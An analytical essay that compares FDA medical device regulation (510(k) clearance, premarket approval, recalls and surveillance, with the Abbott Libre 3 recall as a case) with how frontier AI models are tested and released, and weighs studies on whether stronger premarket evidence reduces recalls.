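# Testing before release or monitoring after it: what the medical device record suggests for frontier AI

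## How do medical devices reach the market, and what is the choice for AI?

A medical device is a product, such as a bandage or a pacemaker, that people use to diagnose, prevent or treat disease and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), an overview for the US Congress. The agency can protect the public from harmful ones in two ways. It can require pre-release assurance, which means that somebody gathers and judges evidence about a product's safety before the public can use it. Or it can let the product go on sale, monitor it, and rely on incident-driven correction, which means changing, restricting or withdrawing the product because something went wrong in use. Real systems combine the two, and people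 disagree about how much to rely on each. A similar disagreement has arisen over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The FreeStyle Libre 3 is a typical product of the mixture. It is a glucose sensor that people with diabetes wear for up to 14 days. It measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends the readings to the wearer's phone, and wearers can use these readings to set their insulin doses. In July 2021 its maker, Abbott, asked the FDA for permission to sell it, and the FDA agreed in May 2022. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, Abbott reused two studies of the previous model, the Libre 2, with 146 adults and 139 children, because the two sensors were physically identical apart from their dimensions. It added one new study of 100 people. Among adults, about 91 per cent of readings came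 within 20 per cent of the reference value.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to throw away certain Libre 3 sensors that could read too low. A wearer who trusts a falsely low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin when neither is safe. By 7 January 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected in the United States, that all the deaths happened abroad, and that Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem. If Abbott is right, a bigger trial before release would probably not have helped, because the fault was in some batches, not in the design. Tighter factory controls might have prevented the fault, but without them someone had to notice it while the sensors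 were in use.

OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It finished training the model in August 2022, tested and adjusted it for about half a year, then published a report on its findings and opened the model to the public. When users found ways around the safeguards, OpenAI changed the model. Proving safety first would have meant naming the harms in advance, agreeing on how to measure them, and holding the model back until someone outside OpenAI was satisfied with the results. Releasing a model, then monitoring and correcting it, gets the benefits to users sooner and reveals faults that testing missed, but it exposes users to those faults.

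### Why devices and not drugs

People who call for an "FDA for AI" often seem to have drugs in mind. A drug is a fixed molecule, so once a trial has shown what it does, the result holds for every later pill. It therefore makes sense to spend years on the trial. US law has required proof of both safety and effectiveness for new drugs since 1962.

Devices are engineered products that their makers keep redesigning. The Libre 3 was a smaller Libre 2 that sent data differently. In March 2023, less than ten months after clearing the Libre 3, the FDA cleared a further submission covering both models, and by the time of the recall Abbott was also selling a Libre 3 Plus. A trial long enough to settle the long-term safety of such a product could easily outlast the version being tested. Software is even easier to change, and some devices are nothing but software. AI is similar, since a developer can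 alter a model overnight, and this similarity is why the device record is a better guide to AI than the drug record.

### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I, the lowest, includes products such as elastic bandages. Makers of these devices must register, list their products, label them properly and report harm, and most face few other requirements. Class II devices, such as stethoscopes and the Libre 3, carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are extra rules for each type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III covers high-risk products such as silicone breast implants. The FDA does not review most device types before sale. Using data for 2002 to 2007, the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) put the exempt share at 67 per cent, almost all of it in class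 I.

Most devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics (materials, design, energy source) as the predicate. If the characteristics differ, the maker must use performance data to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most applicants need no clinical data, so the Libre 3, with data from 100 new volunteers, had more evidence behind it than many products need for clearance. According to Sarata, the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, 82 per cent of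 all the devices it cleared or approved that year.

Clearance means that the new device is about as safe as the old one, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one. These chains commonly end at a device that was on sale before 1976, and the Institute of Medicine pointed out that nobody ever systematically assessed those devices one by one.

A device with no predicate falls into class III by default, even if its risk is low. Since 1997, the De Novo route has let the maker of a new low- or moderate-risk device ask the FDA to put it in class I or II instead. The agency has 120 days to decide. Until 2012, the maker had to fail a 510(k) application first. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and competitors can use the first device as a predicate for their own. Early continuous glucose monitors were class III products and needed the strictest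 review, but Dexcom's G6 sensor took the De Novo route. According to the trade publication NS Medical Devices, the FDA set criteria for the whole type when it authorised the G6, and opened 510(k) clearance to later sensors that met them. The Libre 3 is one of those later sensors.

The strictest review is premarket approval, or PMA, in which the FDA judges the device itself rather than its similarity to another device. The applicant submits its studies, normally including clinical ones, and the agency inspects the factory. A panel of outside experts generally reviews any device that is the first of its kind. The FDA nominally has 180 days to decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

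That assurance can be weaker than it sounds. Dhruva, Darrow and colleagues, in *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices*, describe PMA trials that lack a control group, follow patients only briefly, or measure a stand-in for the benefit that patients care about. They cite Essure, a sterilisation implant for women that the FDA approved in 2002 on data from 926 women followed for at most two years. About 750,000 women went on to receive it. Thousands reported problems such as bleeding, pain and unintended pregnancy, and the maker took it off the market in 2018. Essure is a notorious and atypical case, but a two-year study cannot show what any implant does in its tenth year, whichever regulatory route the maker uses.

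A maker that wants to change an approved device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness files a PMA supplement, and smaller changes need less evidence. A new medical use or a significant change in performance requires clinical data. For a significant change to components or software, laboratory or animal tests may be enough, with some confirming clinical data in some cases. Minor changes to design or software never need clinical data. Sarata quotes observers who think this arrangement helps high-risk devices improve quickly but lets altered versions reach patients without any direct clinical study of the change.

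### After the sale

Once a device is on sale, monitoring depends largely on reports of problems. A manufacturer must send the FDA an adverse event report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The limit drops to five working days if action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

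The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts their number at 2 to 4 million a year. Because these are individual accounts, they don't show how many people used a device without trouble or how many were harmed and never reported it. The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate rates or to compare one device with another.

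The FDA can order studies to get firmer evidence. It can require a post-approval study as a condition of premarket approval, and may withdraw the approval if the maker fails to carry out the study. It can also issue a surveillance order, known as a 522 study, at any time, and can do so for class II devices as well. The FDA may issue one if a device's failure would probably have serious consequences, or if the device stays in the body for more than a year, supports life outside a hospital or similar facility, or will be used by many children.

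These studies have proved hard to finish, partly because patients and doctors gain little by enrolling in a study of a device they can already use. Sarata reports an earlier GAO count of studies ordered up to February 2015. Of 313 post-approval studies, 20 per cent were complete and 72 per cent were under way, most of them on schedule. Of 392 surveillance studies, 2 per cent were complete and 88 per cent were inactive. Some of the orders were recent, which partly explains why so few studies were complete, but not why so many were inactive.

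When a device is found to be faulty, the usual remedy is a recall, which can mean correcting the device or removing it. The FDA grades recalls by danger, and class I is the most serious grade, even though class I devices are the least risky. GAO's example of a class I recall is a blood pump whose catheters were piercing the wall of the heart. Class II covers harm that is temporary, reversible or unlikely to be serious, as when a firm packed artificial joints in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation and early wear. Class III covers faults that are unlikely to cause harm, such as the wrong expiry date one firm printed on a breathing circuit. The FDA placed the Libre 3 recall in class I on 4 February 2026, ten weeks after Abbott's letter.

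Manufacturers begin almost all recalls themselves. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the manufacturer had found the problem in 96 per cent of them. The FDA identified the problem in 145 cases, formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has had the power to order recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. The threat of an order may be enough to make manufacturers act, but the timing of a recall is still normally decided by the manufacturer, which has the most to lose from it.

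### How the balance came about

Under a 1938 law, the FDA could act against a device only once it was on its way to market or already there, and only for faults such as contamination or false labelling. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that doctors placed in the womb, changed this. It went on sale in 1971 without federal review, and by 1974 some 2.2 million American women had received one. It failed more often than its maker claimed, and women who became pregnant while using it had a higher risk of infection and death. The maker recalled it in 1974, months after learning of the hazards.

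Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created the three classes. Unlike the drug law, the amendments required approval before sale only for the highest-risk class, class III, while makers of other devices just had to notify the agency. Even some class III types already on the market could temporarily use 510(k) clearance instead, and this exception lasted for decades.

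A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and injuries and gave the FDA its power to order recalls. But in 1997 Congress told the agency to take the "least burdensome" approach to evidence before sale. The FDA now interprets this to mean requiring the minimum information that will adequately answer the regulatory question.

By then most devices went through the 510(k) route, and the FDA eventually asked the Institute of Medicine whether the route protected patients and promoted innovation. The institute's committee concluded in 2011 that the route had never been meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness, with some exceptions, and could not be made to do so while the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. Between 2005 and 2007, the FDA had decided that 99.5 per cent of the 510(k) devices with new technological characteristics on which it reached a decision were equivalent to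 an earlier device. The committee wanted Congress to replace the route with a system that combined evidence from before and after a device went on sale.

It found the data collected after sale, including recall counts, too poor to settle whether the devices were dangerous. It saw no public-health crisis and found the long use of older products somewhat reassuring. It also could not determine whether the route had helped or hindered innovation, even though the route had existed for 35 years. The FDA kept the 510(k) route but raised its expectations of applicants and, by 2018, had barred more than 1,000 devices from serving as predicates.

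Four years after that verdict, the FDA's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) set out how the agency would move some data collection for its highest-risk devices to the period after approval. The agency reasoned that rare and long-term harms take much time and money to study, that trials never fully match ordinary practice, and that waiting for every answer would keep useful devices from patients. The underlying statute covers only effectiveness data, requiring the agency to consider whether controls after sale can reduce how much it needs beforehand. The guidance goes further, allowing the agency to leave questions about uncommon or minor risks, and about the long-term balance of benefit and risk, until after approval.

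The FDA itself warned that patient safety could suffer if the later data did not arrive on time. Given the state of the surveillance studies that year, timely data was a demanding condition. The agency went ahead anyway. *FDA Looks to Fine-Tune the Balance* (Brennan, 2016) reported that by August 2016 it had reviewed every type of PMA device approved before 2010 to see where it could ask for less before approval and rely more on controls afterwards.

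### How a frontier AI model is released

Releasing an AI model involves many of the same steps, but the developer runs nearly all of them. After training, the developer does not fully know what the model can do. Staff measure its abilities with standard tests and look for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or giving useful help with weapons. They also try to provoke bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. They adjust the model, add filters and test again. Sometimes outsiders, such as a government institute, an independent evaluator or a group of specialists, also test the model before release. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4.

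The developer then decides whether the results are good enough, often against a safety policy it wrote itself. It publishes a report, usually called a system card, at about the time of release. Some developers release a model in stages, first to a limited group and then more widely as evidence comes in. Otherwise the model goes straight into a chat application and other companies' products, and millions of people may be using it within days.

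From then on, the developer does post-deployment monitoring, the AI counterpart of device surveillance. It watches for misuse and failure, takes complaints, and changes the model or the filters around it. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change or withdraw every copy at once without writing to customers, and in this respect it is far better placed than Abbott. But it cannot take back copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download once it is released.

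By this time, the next version is usually well into development. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo eight months after GPT-4, and GPT-4o six months after that. The leading developers now release new versions within months, and sometimes weeks. They call learning from each version's use "iterative deployment".

A regulator could treat each new AI model much as the FDA treats a new glucose sensor. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US government study of AI accountability, suggested that notification before release might suit limited-risk AI systems, but acknowledged that it could slow developers down. It also cited the FDA's incident database as an example for AI and recommended considering both pre-release review and post-release reporting, at least for high-risk systems.

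But 510(k) clearance requires a new device to have the same intended use as one already on the market, and a general-purpose model has no particular intended use. People use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about chest pain. A developer comparing a new model with its previous one would also have to show that the new model's abilities raise no different questions of safety, even though those abilities are usually the reason for releasing it.

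## Do devices with stronger evidence before approval get recalled less?

The argument for requiring proof before a product goes on sale depends on that proof preventing harm afterwards. Comparing the two main routes to market for medical devices is a rough test of this, because premarket approval (PMA) normally requires clinical evidence and 510(k) clearance usually does not. If clinical evidence keeps bad devices off the market, makers should have to recall a smaller fraction of PMA devices than of 510(k) devices. Researchers using the FDA's databases disagree about whether they do, mostly because they counted differently. One group found that PMA devices had less than a tenth of the recall risk of 510(k) devices, and another found that they had nearly three times the risk.

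### Shares and rates

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked up how the products in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. These were the recalls that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the products (71 per cent) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19 per cent) had premarket approval, and 8 were exempt from review. The other 4 were counterfeits or other products that had gone through none of these routes, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

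Their 71 per cent is a share of recalls, so it depends on how many devices use each route. Hall (2011), in *A Delicate Balance*, testimony to a US Senate committee, pointed out that the FDA received around 3,500 510(k) submissions a year and only 20 to 40 original PMA applications. Hall, a law professor, was not a neutral witness, since he also advised a coalition of 510(k) interests and ran a small device company, but later counts support him on this point. According to FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011), Zuckerman's 80 recalls came to about 0.48 per cent of 16,522 cleared devices. By the same rough arithmetic, 21 recalls out of 100 to 200 PMA applications over five years is at least 10 per cent. Neither figure is a true rate, since some of the recalled devices had been on sale since before 2005, but that cannot explain so wide a gap.

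Zuckerman's count is still useful for deciding where to spend a safety budget, because most of the serious recalls involved 510(k) devices. Thirteen of the 113 recalls involved high-risk class III devices that had nevertheless come through the 510(k) route. The count cannot show that a 510(k) device is more likely than a PMA device to be recalled.

To calculate a recall rate, researchers have to track all the devices that reached the market. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, did this for the Institute of Medicine's inquiry, using databases supplied by the FDA. Of the 510(k) clearances granted between 2003 and 2009, 1.6 per cent had led to a recall within a year and 8.5 per cent within six years. The yearly risk was highest in the first three years, at 1.6 to 1.9 per cent, and had fallen to about 1 per cent by the fifth. Maisel analysed only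 510(k) devices, so he could not compare their recall rate with that of devices approved by other routes.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) analyzed both routes together in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. They listed every device that the FDA cleared or approved for the first time from 2008 to 2017 and searched for recalls through the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
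|---|---|---|
| New devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all new devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Devices with at least one recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Recall rate | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 | 16 |
| Class I recall rate | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The 510(k) devices make up 97 per cent of the recalled devices but still have the lower recall rate, because they make up 98.9 per cent of the market. The gap between those shares is small, but the difference is large for the PMA devices. Makers recalled 84 of the 310 PMA devices, and would have recalled about 33 at the 510(k) rate. At the PMA rate, they would have recalled more than 7,600 of the 510(k) devices.

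A device cleared in 2008 could be followed for up to 12 years, but one cleared at the end of 2017 could be followed for only two. Dubin and colleagues allowed for this with a Cox model, which compares the risk of a first recall at each point in time among devices that have not yet had one. At any given age, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, a figure known as the hazard ratio. For class I recalls, the most serious grade, the ratio was 7.3, but this rests on just 16 PMA devices and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1. Nine years after reaching the market, an estimated 32 per cent of PMA devices and 13 per cent of 510(k) devices had been recalled at least once. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* supports the 510(k) figure, reporting that 11.4 per cent of 35,176 cleared devices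 had a class I or class II recall.

People still mistake a route's share of recalls for its recall rate. *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* found that most recalled foot and ankle devices were 510(k) products, and treats this as further support for the view that PMA products are less likely to be recalled. MedTech Dive reported the figure as 158 out of 161. But 99.6 per cent of all new orthopaedic devices in Dubin's data had come through the 510(k) route, so 158 out of 161 is about what one would expect if the route made no difference. The error is larger for heart devices. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) summarises a study of 157 devices with class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, of which 71 per cent were 510(k) devices and 29 per cent PMA devices. PMA devices made up only 3 per cent of new heart devices in Dubin's data,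 so their share of the recalled devices was almost ten times their share of new devices.

### Why an orthopaedic study found the opposite

A 2016 comparison by Day and colleagues did use rates and found the opposite. It covered recalls from 2002 to 2012 at the 20 companies with the most recalls. By their calculation, makers had recalled 17.8 per cent of 510(k) devices and 1.6 per cent of PMA devices, which made the 510(k) devices 11.5 times as likely to be recalled.

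Dubin and colleagues criticise the choice of companies and the way Day's group assigned each company to a single specialty, which counted everything Medtronic made as orthopaedic. These are real faults, but they could not turn a threefold difference in one direction into an elevenfold difference in the other. The more likely cause of the reversal is PMA supplements, the applications to change an approved device.

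Dubin and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had counted supplements as new devices, and an abstract from Day's own group nearly confirms it. *FDA Approval and Recall Trends for Orthopaedic Devices* (Rozenshteyn, Park and colleagues, 2015) reported that the annual number of PMA approvals across all specialties rose by 88 each year from 1992 to 2012. At that rate, the FDA would have approved well over a thousand more in 2012 than in 1992. Dubin and colleagues found an average of 31 new PMA devices a year, so only supplements could account for the difference.

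Counting supplements as separate approvals lowers the PMA recall rate because the FDA's database almost never lists a recall under a supplement. It lists the recall under the original approval's number, even if a later change introduced the fault, as happened with the Sprint Fidelis, a Medtronic heart lead. A PMA device with 20 supplements and one recall therefore appears as one recall among 21 approvals.

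The same effect shows up in *Assessment of Cardiovascular and Noncardiovascular Medical Device Recalls* (Somberg, McEwen and Molnar, 2014), which reported serious recall rates for 2005 to 2012 of 0.92 per cent for 510(k) devices and 0.45 per cent for PMA devices. The 510(k) figure is close to Dubin's 0.8 per cent, but the PMA figure is less than a tenth of Dubin's 5.2 per cent, because Somberg and colleagues divided by 5,728 approvals in eight years and Dubin and colleagues divided by 310 in ten. Almost the whole dispute is about that denominator. Hall also used a large one when he told the senators that PMA devices, too, had an excellent record, with fewer than 0.5 per cent of submissions leading to a class I recall. He had found 16 such recalls, which is less than 0.5 per cent only if there were more than about 3,200 submissions, so he must have been counting supplements, and in his case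 he said so.

Dubin's method is better, but it also has a bias, which makes PMA devices look worse. A 510(k) device has no supplements, so a maker that changes one significantly has to file a new 510(k), and the new version counts as a new device. Abbott's Libre 2 and Libre 3 glucose sensors would appear as separate entries, each counted as recalled or not recalled. In Maisel's data, 16 per cent of clearances were "special" 510(k)s, which makers file when they modify their own products. A PMA device, by contrast, keeps one number through all its versions, and a recall of any version counts against it. The studies that Dubin and colleagues cite found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, depending on the type.

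So Somberg's way of counting makes premarket approval look better than it is, and Dubin's makes it look worse. A fair comparison would follow each version of each device on both sides, which neither study did. It would probably give a hazard ratio below 2.7, but it is hard to say whether the ratio would be below 1.

### Riskier devices

Even with a perfect count, the comparison would be confounded by how dangerous the devices are. PMA devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, are riskier to begin with. A loose connection that would be a nuisance in a powered wheelchair can kill someone with a pacemaker. PMA devices might therefore have more recalls, and more serious ones, however well the FDA reviewed them.

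Risky devices that did not go through premarket approval (PMA) can help separate the effect of risk from the effect of PMA review. A small number of class III devices came through the 510(k) route under an exception that Congress left in the 1976 law. In Maisel's data, they made up 5.6 per cent of the clearances that ended in a recall and 1.7 per cent of the rest, so their odds of recall were about 3.4 times those of other 510(k) devices. Devices that keep patients alive made up 8.5 per cent of the recalled group and 3.2 per cent of the rest, for odds about 2.8 times as high. None of these devices had PMA review, but the gap between them and ordinary 510(k) devices is about as wide as the gap that Dubin and colleagues found between the two routes, so risk alone could account for all of Dubin's ratio of 2.7.

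If it does, then PMA devices had about as many recalls as one would expect from equally risky devices without PMA review, which is disappointing for clinical evidence. But the calculation is crude. It combines two studies that cover different years, and if the counting method inflated the PMA figure, it could have hidden a real benefit.

Comparing devices within one medical specialty leaves most of the difference in risk, since heart devices include both pacemakers and stethoscopes. Dubin's tables show that 33 per cent of PMA heart devices were recalled, against 13 per cent of 510(k) heart devices. In orthopaedics the order reverses, with 1 of 24 PMA devices recalled against 11 per cent of 510(k) devices, though even at the 510(k) rate one would expect only two or three PMA recalls. Rates also vary a great deal within a single route, so the type of device seems to matter at least as much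 as the route. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) gives a ten-year recall risk of 25 per cent for 510(k) hip and knee implants. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports recalls for 197 of the 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023, or 6 per cent.

If clinical trials weed out badly designed devices, recalls of PMA devices should mostly involve faults that no trial could catch, such as a bad batch from the factory. Hall and his assistants sorted 118 class I recalls from 2005 to 2009 by cause. They judged that the problem could, at least in theory, have been found before sale in 7 of the 16 PMA recalls (44 per cent) and 43 of the 95 510(k) recalls (45 per cent). The expected difference does not appear, but with only 16 PMA recalls, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

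There is also some evidence that faster review leads to more recalls within the PMA route. Healio's *Certain medical devices with FDA priority review have higher recall rates* (2020) covers a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that compared PMA devices under priority review, which moves an application to the front of the queue, with those under standard review. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, makers recalled 62 per cent of the 29 priority devices and 30 per cent of the 201 others, and recalled the priority devices a median of 6.5 months sooner. The researchers worried that the FDA was putting speed ahead of evidence, and they may be right. But the FDA gives priority to new treatments for life-threatening or severely disabling conditions, so here too the devices reviewed faster were probably the riskier ones.

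### Comparing high-risk devices with each other

Studying only high-risk devices removes much of the confounding. In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) examined whether devices with better trials had fewer recalls. Their sample was 193 devices for treating patients that received FDA premarket approval from 2014 to 2023, and they followed the devices until July 2025. Nearly three-quarters were implants, and about half were for the heart and blood vessels.

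*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 68 of the devices (35.2 per cent) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4 per cent) had a class I recall. "Serious" must therefore include recalls below class I, and probably means class I and class II together. The 35 per cent is close to Dubin's estimate of 32 per cent for any recall within nine years. In two separate samples, then, about a third of the devices that passed the FDA's strictest review later needed a correction or removal.

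The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Researchers had followed patients for a median of 6 to 9 months in the pivotal studies, the main trials on which approval rests. Most of the faults seem to have been there from the start, even though the recalls came much later. Mooghali and colleagues traced 71.7 per cent of the recalls to causes that dated from before sale and only 10.6 per cent to causes that arose afterwards. The most common group of causes, at 37.2 per cent, was faults in design or in the choice of parts and materials.

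Hall reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2011, attributing about 55 per cent of class I recalls to problems that arose after release. The two samples differ, since most of Hall's devices came through the 510(k) route, but the definitions probably matter more. Hall treated every manufacturing error as a problem that arose after release. Mooghali and colleagues attributed 18.6 per cent of recalls to process control (control of how the factory makes the product), which is more than their total for all causes arising after release, so they must have classed at least some of these faults differently. If a factory process was never adequate, the fault can be dated to the design of the process, before release, or to the first bad batch, after it. Manufacturing and design each account for a little over 28 per cent of 510(k) recalls in Maisel's breakdown, so reclassifying one of these categories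 would change the conclusion.

A trial can also miss a fault that exists before sale. Suppose a design flaw injures one patient in 1,000. A trial of 300 patients has about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one such injury, and the investigators might not recognise it. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one injury, the trial would need about 3,000 patients. Once 100,000 people have the device, the flaw will injure about 100 of them. Hall argued that more clinical testing would do almost nothing to reduce class I recalls, since under 9 per cent of them involved a possible undiscovered clinical risk, and that makers should improve their design controls and laboratory tests. He went too far, because a trial can also expose a design flaw through the injuries the flaw causes. But for many of these faults, a better laboratory test would be cheaper than a bigger trial and more likely to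 work.

Mooghali and colleagues did find one sign that trial quality matters. Some pivotal studies are single-arm, meaning every patient gets the device. Among devices approved on single-arm studies with no comparison group of any kind, 33.3 per cent later had a class I recall. The figure was 12.4 per cent when the investigators compared their patients with a group from another time or place, and 6.3 per cent when the trial had a comparison group running alongside. These large differences are what one would expect if stronger evidence led to safer devices.

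Still, this evidence is thin. Only 20 devices had class I recalls, and they were divided among three kinds of study. A difference this large would arise by chance 3 per cent of the time, which is unimpressive given that the researchers tested many features of the devices, the studies and the reviews. Confounding may again be a problem, because investigators often use single-arm designs where a comparison group would be impractical or unethical, for instance in very ill patients. Most of the other features that Mooghali and colleagues examined did not predict recalls. One that did was whether the device supported or sustained life. Of the devices that did, 23.3 per cent had a class I recall, against 4.5 per cent of the others. All these devices had passed the same review, so this fivefold difference makes Dubin's 7.3 seem much weaker as evidence about premarket approval.

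They concluded that evaluation before sale is a limited guide to later safety, and that surveillance afterwards is critical. The first claim follows from their data. The second is reasonable if faults take 2.6 years to surface, but it does not follow directly, because they did not test whether better surveillance reduces harm.

### What a recall measures

All these studies use recalls as a stand-in for harm. A recall happens when somebody notices a problem and acts on it, so closely watched devices tend to have more recalls. Mooghali and colleagues found serious recalls in 40.0 per cent of the devices for which the FDA had required a post-approval study and in 22.6 per cent of the others. The difference arises either because the FDA orders studies of the devices it is most worried about or because the studies find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. The second explanation is also relevant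 to Dubin's results, because makers of PMA devices are more often required to keep collecting data.

The number of recalls depends heavily on how much attention devices get, as the FDA's own history shows. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) shows annual recalls rising by 97 per cent between the fiscal years 2003 and 2012, from 604 to 1,190. When the FDA left out radiology devices, and also firms that its inspectors had cited for failing to report or document corrections properly, the rise was 27 per cent. Radiology recalls had jumped from just over 100 a year to about 250 after the FDA held public meetings on radiation exposure in 2010 and the national press took up the subject. Some firms admitted that they had become more vigilant about reporting. In Dubin's study, which covers devices cleared from 2008 on, radiology is the only specialty with a significantly higher recall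 risk than orthopaedics. This may be because the scanners were unusually bad or because they got extra attention.

Many recalls also come before anyone has been hurt. In 1989 GAO looked at the 48 class I recalls of the previous six fiscal years and found no harm to health in 42 per cent of them. For the later period, the FDA compared the class I recalls with a matched sample of class II recalls and found deaths associated with 25 per cent of the class I recalls and 1 per cent of the others. Studies of class I recalls therefore come closer to measuring harm than studies of all recalls, but three-quarters of the class I recalls had no known death associated with them. A recall that prevents an injury is a success for monitoring, yet it counts against the device just as much as the Libre 3 recall, which involved deaths and injuries.

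Serious harm can also occur without a recall. Bayer withdrew Essure, the sterilisation implant, without a formal recall, so it does not count as a recalled device in Dubin's data. The FDA placed the recall of the DePuy ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in class II and the recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year in class I, but Dubin and colleagues judge that the hip implant did far more damage to public health. In Maisel's data, 70 per cent of the death reports about 510(k) devices involved devices that had not been recalled. Some of those devices were surely blameless, since a report does not prove that the device caused the death. But the reports on which many recalls depend also undercount harm. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found at least 12,000 uncounted adverse events, after the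 FDA let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

The largest gap in the recall data is that they exclude devices that never went on sale. If the FDA rejects a dangerous implant, or a maker abandons one after a bad trial, patients avoid injuries that no recall database records. Premarket approval could therefore prevent a great deal of harm even with a 32 per cent recall rate among the devices it lets through. Measuring that benefit requires comparing places or periods in which regulators required different amounts of evidence for the same kind of device.

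## What happens when regulators demand more or less evidence?

Two differences in regulation let us compare similar devices that faced different evidence requirements. The European Union long required less evidence than the United States for the same kinds of implant, and the FDA has sometimes moved a whole type of device into a less strictly regulated class while leaving similar types where they were. These comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of routes to market, but they are not true experiments, because makers choose where to launch a device first and the FDA relaxes its rules for the types it considers safest.

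### Devices approved first in Europe

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify medical devices, and a maker can choose which one to hire. According to Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), the EU required makers of high-risk devices to show that the devices were safe and performed as intended, usually with a fairly small trial. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomised trial. The EU tightened its rules in 2017, after the period the studies below cover.

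Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 and found at least one for 11 of the 77 devices approved first in the US (14 per cent) and 62 of the other 232 (27 per cent). After adjusting for time, medical specialty, regulatory route and company size, they estimated that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the hazard of an alert or recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

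American requirements that kept bad devices out would produce this result, but makers' choices could explain part of it. Of the 232 devices, 103 never received US approval. Makers also had more reason to start in Europe with their riskiest products. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that the median gap between the two approvals was one month for devices that needed 510(k) clearance and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. A company with a simple product therefore gained little time by going to Europe first. Adjusting for the US regulatory route removes some of this bias, but devices on the same route can still differ a lot in risk.

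Poor European data, on the other hand, may have led Hwang and colleagues to underestimate the gap. The EU had no public database of recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes an attempt to find out more about 192 devices that makers had withdrawn or recalled in Britain. Only four manufacturers supplied the information. Recalls of devices sold only in Europe were therefore easy to miss.

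Recall data also leave out much of what US and European regulators disagreed about. According to Grennan and Town, the Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both markets, and the FDA responded by pointing to 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had caused significant harm, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's standard for effectiveness. If a heart implant works somewhat worse than its rivals, its maker will probably never recall it, but more patients will need a second procedure.

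### What European doctors learned from American trials

Grennan and Town therefore looked at which products doctors chose. They studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, using monthly prices and quantities from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But American doctors knew more about the stents they implanted. A typical stent entering the US market had been through two trials with 1,313 patients in total, compared with one trial of 280 patients for a stent entering Europe. Those figures cover only stents with published trials, and four-fifths of the stents entering Europe had no published trials.

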